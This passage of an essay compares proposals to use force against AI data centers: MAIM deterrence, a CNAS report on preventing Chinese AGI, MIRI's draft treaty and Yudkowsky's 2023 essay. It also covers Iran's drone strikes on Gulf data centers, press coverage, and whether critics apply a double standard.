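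Delaney observes that supporters of MAIM might not want American AI companies to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, because China would have less reason to use missiles if its spies could see what the companies were doing and its hackers could disrupt it. Opponents of MAIM would want hardened data centers and a promise of severe retaliation. Both sides could support research on verification, since it would be useful for any agreement.

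Whether MAIM would work is a separate question from whether it is desirable. For Delaney, its desirability depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without a long delay, and how much better or worse the future would be if China shared control of it. Someone who thinks safety is nearly impossible without a delay might accept some strikes and some risk of war. Yudkowsky reasons similarly, but he wants a ban that applies to everyone.

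### The American report on China

Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where he now works. The report, published on August 27, examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. Stokes defines AGI as AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks, a much lower bar than superintelligence. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, but does not predict when it will arrive.

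One of the nine recommendations in the published summary is to "conduct a scenario exercise" on "when and how the United States might intervene" to stop China from developing AGI. In such an exercise, officials act out a crisis to find out what choices they would face. Stokes also recommends talks with China about AI, better ways to track its progress, and preparations to copy or steal AGI if China gets it first. The summary does not mention military strikes.

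Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as saying that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." Stokes listed strikes before China develops AGI among the options to consider. He also warned that bombing would cross a line that the United States and China have never crossed, and that planners would have to weigh the risk of a general war. He thought a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

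One reader accused journalists of inventing the quotations because the word "bombing" did not appear on the think tank's web page. The reader had probably checked only the summary, which differs from the full report.

The headlines grew stronger within a week. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), from September 5, was a fair description. By September 11, some coverage had dropped the word "consider." *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) presented the instruction in its title as Stokes's own advice, and WinFuture's headline called the proposal crazy (*Irrer Vorschlag*, 2026). The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-written entry in a database of AI hazards, also presented an option as a recommendation. In 2023, coverage of Yudkowsky's essay dropped its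 conditions in much the same way.

Planning a strike is different from recommending one. Armies plan for wars they hope never to fight, and an exercise might persuade American officials that bombing China would be a disaster. But the difference is easy to exaggerate, because a government does not rehearse options it has ruled out. Stokes also said at an online event that American agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

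Stokes's own analysis gives reasons for caution. He writes that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance," because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military strength at a reasonable cost. He also finds that AGI matters less to China's AI developers than to Silicon Valley, and that nobody may be able to tell when it arrives. A strike might therefore start a war over an advantage that China would never have gained, when nobody could be sure AGI was close.

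Critics focused on the danger of war. WinFuture reports that the arms analyst William Hartung called the plans reckless because they risked a direct war between two nuclear powers. Chinese state media likened armed attacks on civilian infrastructure to terrorism and feared that discussing such plans would harden attitudes in Washington when the two countries needed dialogue. That concern is reasonable, because the American and Chinese presidents had agreed only in May to set up a channel for talks on AI.

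### Iran's attacks in the Gulf

Iran had attacked Amazon's data centers in the Gulf before Stokes's report appeared, though nobody had alleged that the centers were being used to train a dangerous AI.

The attacks show that a country with fairly simple weapons can easily hit a data center. X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026) reports that Iran used Shahed drones, which cost far less than the cruise missiles and aircraft that people usually imagine in such a strike. The title is wrong about the law, because attacking a civilian building does not make it a legitimate target.

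Security specialists now treat attacks on data centers as a practical problem. The Modern War Institute at West Point has discussed how to defend AI data centers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may focus more on these facilities as the industry expands, to harm their rivals. Fortune (2026) reports that David Deptula, a retired American general, called data "a strategic asset" because it will connect the military's aircraft, missiles and drones.

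Iran's attacks on data centers make such strikes easier to imagine, but not more acceptable. Iran was already at war with the United States and was hitting many kinds of targets across the region. Its attacks are a precedent for striking an enemy's infrastructure in wartime, but a poor precedent for a peacetime strike meant to prevent a catastrophe.

### How the proposals differ

The table compares the three proposals with Iran's attacks. The column on the AI treaty describes MIRI's draft.

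| | Draft AI treaty | MAIM | Stokes's report | Iran's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep everyone from building superintelligence | Keep any one country from dominating through AI | Keep China from reaching AGI first | Harm an enemy and its partners in wartime |
| Authorization | A treaty, with no vote before a strike | None; each country decides | The U.S. government alone | The Iranian government alone |
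| Target | Any large cluster that breaks the limits, in any country | A rival's most advanced AI project | Data centers that train or run Chinese AGI | Commercial data centers in two Gulf states |
| Warning | A published rule, but no notice of a particular strike | A ladder that rivals know about and that starts with milder steps | Talks with China, but no published limit in the recommendations | No rule that the owners could have obeyed to stay safe |
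| Does the attacker accept the same limit? | Yes | Only because it fears sabotage too | No | No limit was involved |

The purpose of a strike matters most when the danger is an AI that nobody can control. Suppose the United States bombed a Chinese data center on Monday and an American company began an equally large training run on Tuesday. The danger of human extinction would be nearly the same as before, and it might be greater, because the two governments would be close to war and less willing to slow down. A strike under the treaty would remove more of the danger, because the attackers would have stopped their own projects first.

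Someone who thinks AGI will be easy to control, and who most fears an authoritarian government using it to rule the world, could reasonably prefer Stokes's approach. To them, it matters a great deal who builds AGI first, and a universal ban would give up the benefits of AI to prevent an accident they do not expect. But China's leaders could make the same argument about an American AGI, so this reasoning would equally support Chinese strikes on the United States.

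MAIM's main attraction is that any country could threaten any other, so in theory none could get far ahead. But only a few governments could carry out the threat against a great power, and small countries would have no say in what counted as going too far. The treaty would give small members a published rule and an equal right to act on it, though the United States and China would control the Executive Council.

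A rule that applies to one country also comes closer to extremism in Berger's sense, which depends on hostility toward another group. Stokes's scenario is not extremist by that definition, because China could avoid an attack by not developing AGI. But this condition is much less fair than the treaty's, since the United States would be forbidding China to develop AGI while trying to develop it itself.

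### The charge of a double standard

Yudkowsky's defenders complain that people treat bombing data centers as strategy when a security expert proposes it and as fanaticism when a critic of AI does. They can point out that TIME published his 2023 essay and, two years later, a summary of MAIM by Hendrycks and his coauthors. Schmidt, one of those coauthors, did not become known for wanting to bomb data centers.

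An online discussion of the MAIM paper gives some support to this complaint. One participant, who works on policy in Washington, was puzzled that people in AI policy avoided mentioning military options. American officials have already said that they might answer some cyberattacks with force. The participant wrote that in Washington it would be a gaffe to call something a major threat to national security and then rule out using the military against it. Another participant had heard people describe Yudkowsky's mention of airstrikes as one of the worst things anyone had done for AI policy. These people's main evidence was that opponents had mocked it.

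A third participant thought Yudkowsky's proposal was similar to the upper part of the MAIM ladder but much less complete. In this view, it skipped the milder steps and did not explain how governments would reach an agreement, track chips or keep the limit effective as algorithms improved. This criticism is only partly fair, since the TIME essay did call for tracking every GPU sold and lowering the limit over time, though it did not explain how.

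The best test for a double standard is how the same people judged both proposals. Futurism, for example, was equally harsh on both men, even though Stokes had government experience. In 2023 it reported that Yudkowsky wanted to end AI "by any means necessary," which he had not written. In 2026 Wilkins, writing in Futurism, mocked Stokes's "brilliant idea" to "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens."

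Others also reacted harshly to Stokes, using words like "crazy," "reckless" and "terrorism." The broad claim that security experts escape criticism for such proposals is therefore false. Policy specialists may still apply a narrower double standard, since some seem to have been more embarrassed by Yudkowsky's essay than by MAIM, but a few forum comments are weak evidence of how common this is.

The two men also drew different kinds of criticism. Hartung's objection to Stokes was about consequences, while many of Yudkowsky's critics made claims about his character, such as Andreessen's talk of an "apocalypse cult." An accusation of fanaticism is much harder to answer than an objection about consequences, which someone can answer by showing that the risk of war is small or worth taking. Arguing more urgently that the danger is real may only make the accused person sound more fanatical.

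Some differences could justify judging Yudkowsky more harshly. He advocated a policy, while Stokes listed options and Hendrycks and his coauthors were partly making a prediction. Yudkowsky was also far more certain of disaster, and such certainty may lead a person to accept risks they would otherwise reject. He wrote that governments should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange, whereas Stokes presented the risk of war as something for planners to weigh.

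These are good reasons to examine his estimate of the danger carefully, but weaker reasons to call only his proposal extremist. Hendrycks and his coauthors also want rivals to expect sabotage, and threatening sabotage carries some risk of war, however calmly they describe it. The lack of milder steps was a serious fault in the 2023 essay, but MIRI's later draft treaty puts sanctions and other measures before force, except in emergencies.

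Familiarity probably explains much of the difference in tone. Governments have fought wars for national advantage for thousands of years, so a plan to keep China from getting ahead sounds ordinary even when it could kill millions, while a plan to save humanity from a machine sounds like science fiction. A consistent critic would judge both by whether the strike is necessary, how many people it might kill, and who decides. By those tests, a treaty strike against the last rogue data center would be easier to defend than an American strike to keep a lead over China, although Article XII shares the American plan's fault of relying on one state's judgment.

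### Expert and public opinion

The idea of striking data centers is closer to the mainstream than it was in 2023, at least among people who study security. They can now discuss such strikes in think-tank reports and plan defenses against them. That doesn't mean they approve, and Delaney still describes missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects as "far outside the current Overton window," the range of politically acceptable ideas. Delaney adds that this can change quickly, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

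Public support for regulating AI would not show that people accept military force. Someone can sign a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, as tens of thousands did in 2025, and still be horrified by the thought of bombing a foreign data center. Delaney expects Americans to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning a decisive advantage in AI. If that is right, they might reject both Stokes's strikes and a treaty strike on a nuclear power, but accept a treaty strike on a weaker country that could not retaliate.

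A useful poll on enforcement would therefore have to describe the case in some detail. People's answers might depend on whether the country was China or a small dictatorship, whether several governments had approved the strike or a single president had ordered it, and whether the building was empty or had people working inside. A pollster who asked only whether countries should "enforce" an AI treaty would learn little, since many respondents would be thinking of fines. The opposite mistake would be to ask about "bombing data centers" without mentioning the treaty, which many of the headlines left out.

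Voters who feel threatened by China may find it easier to support a strike that protects an American lead than one that enforces limits on American companies too. Strikes for national advantage might then become respectable before an enforced treaty did, even though they would do less to prevent extinction and would give China the same excuse to attack the United States.
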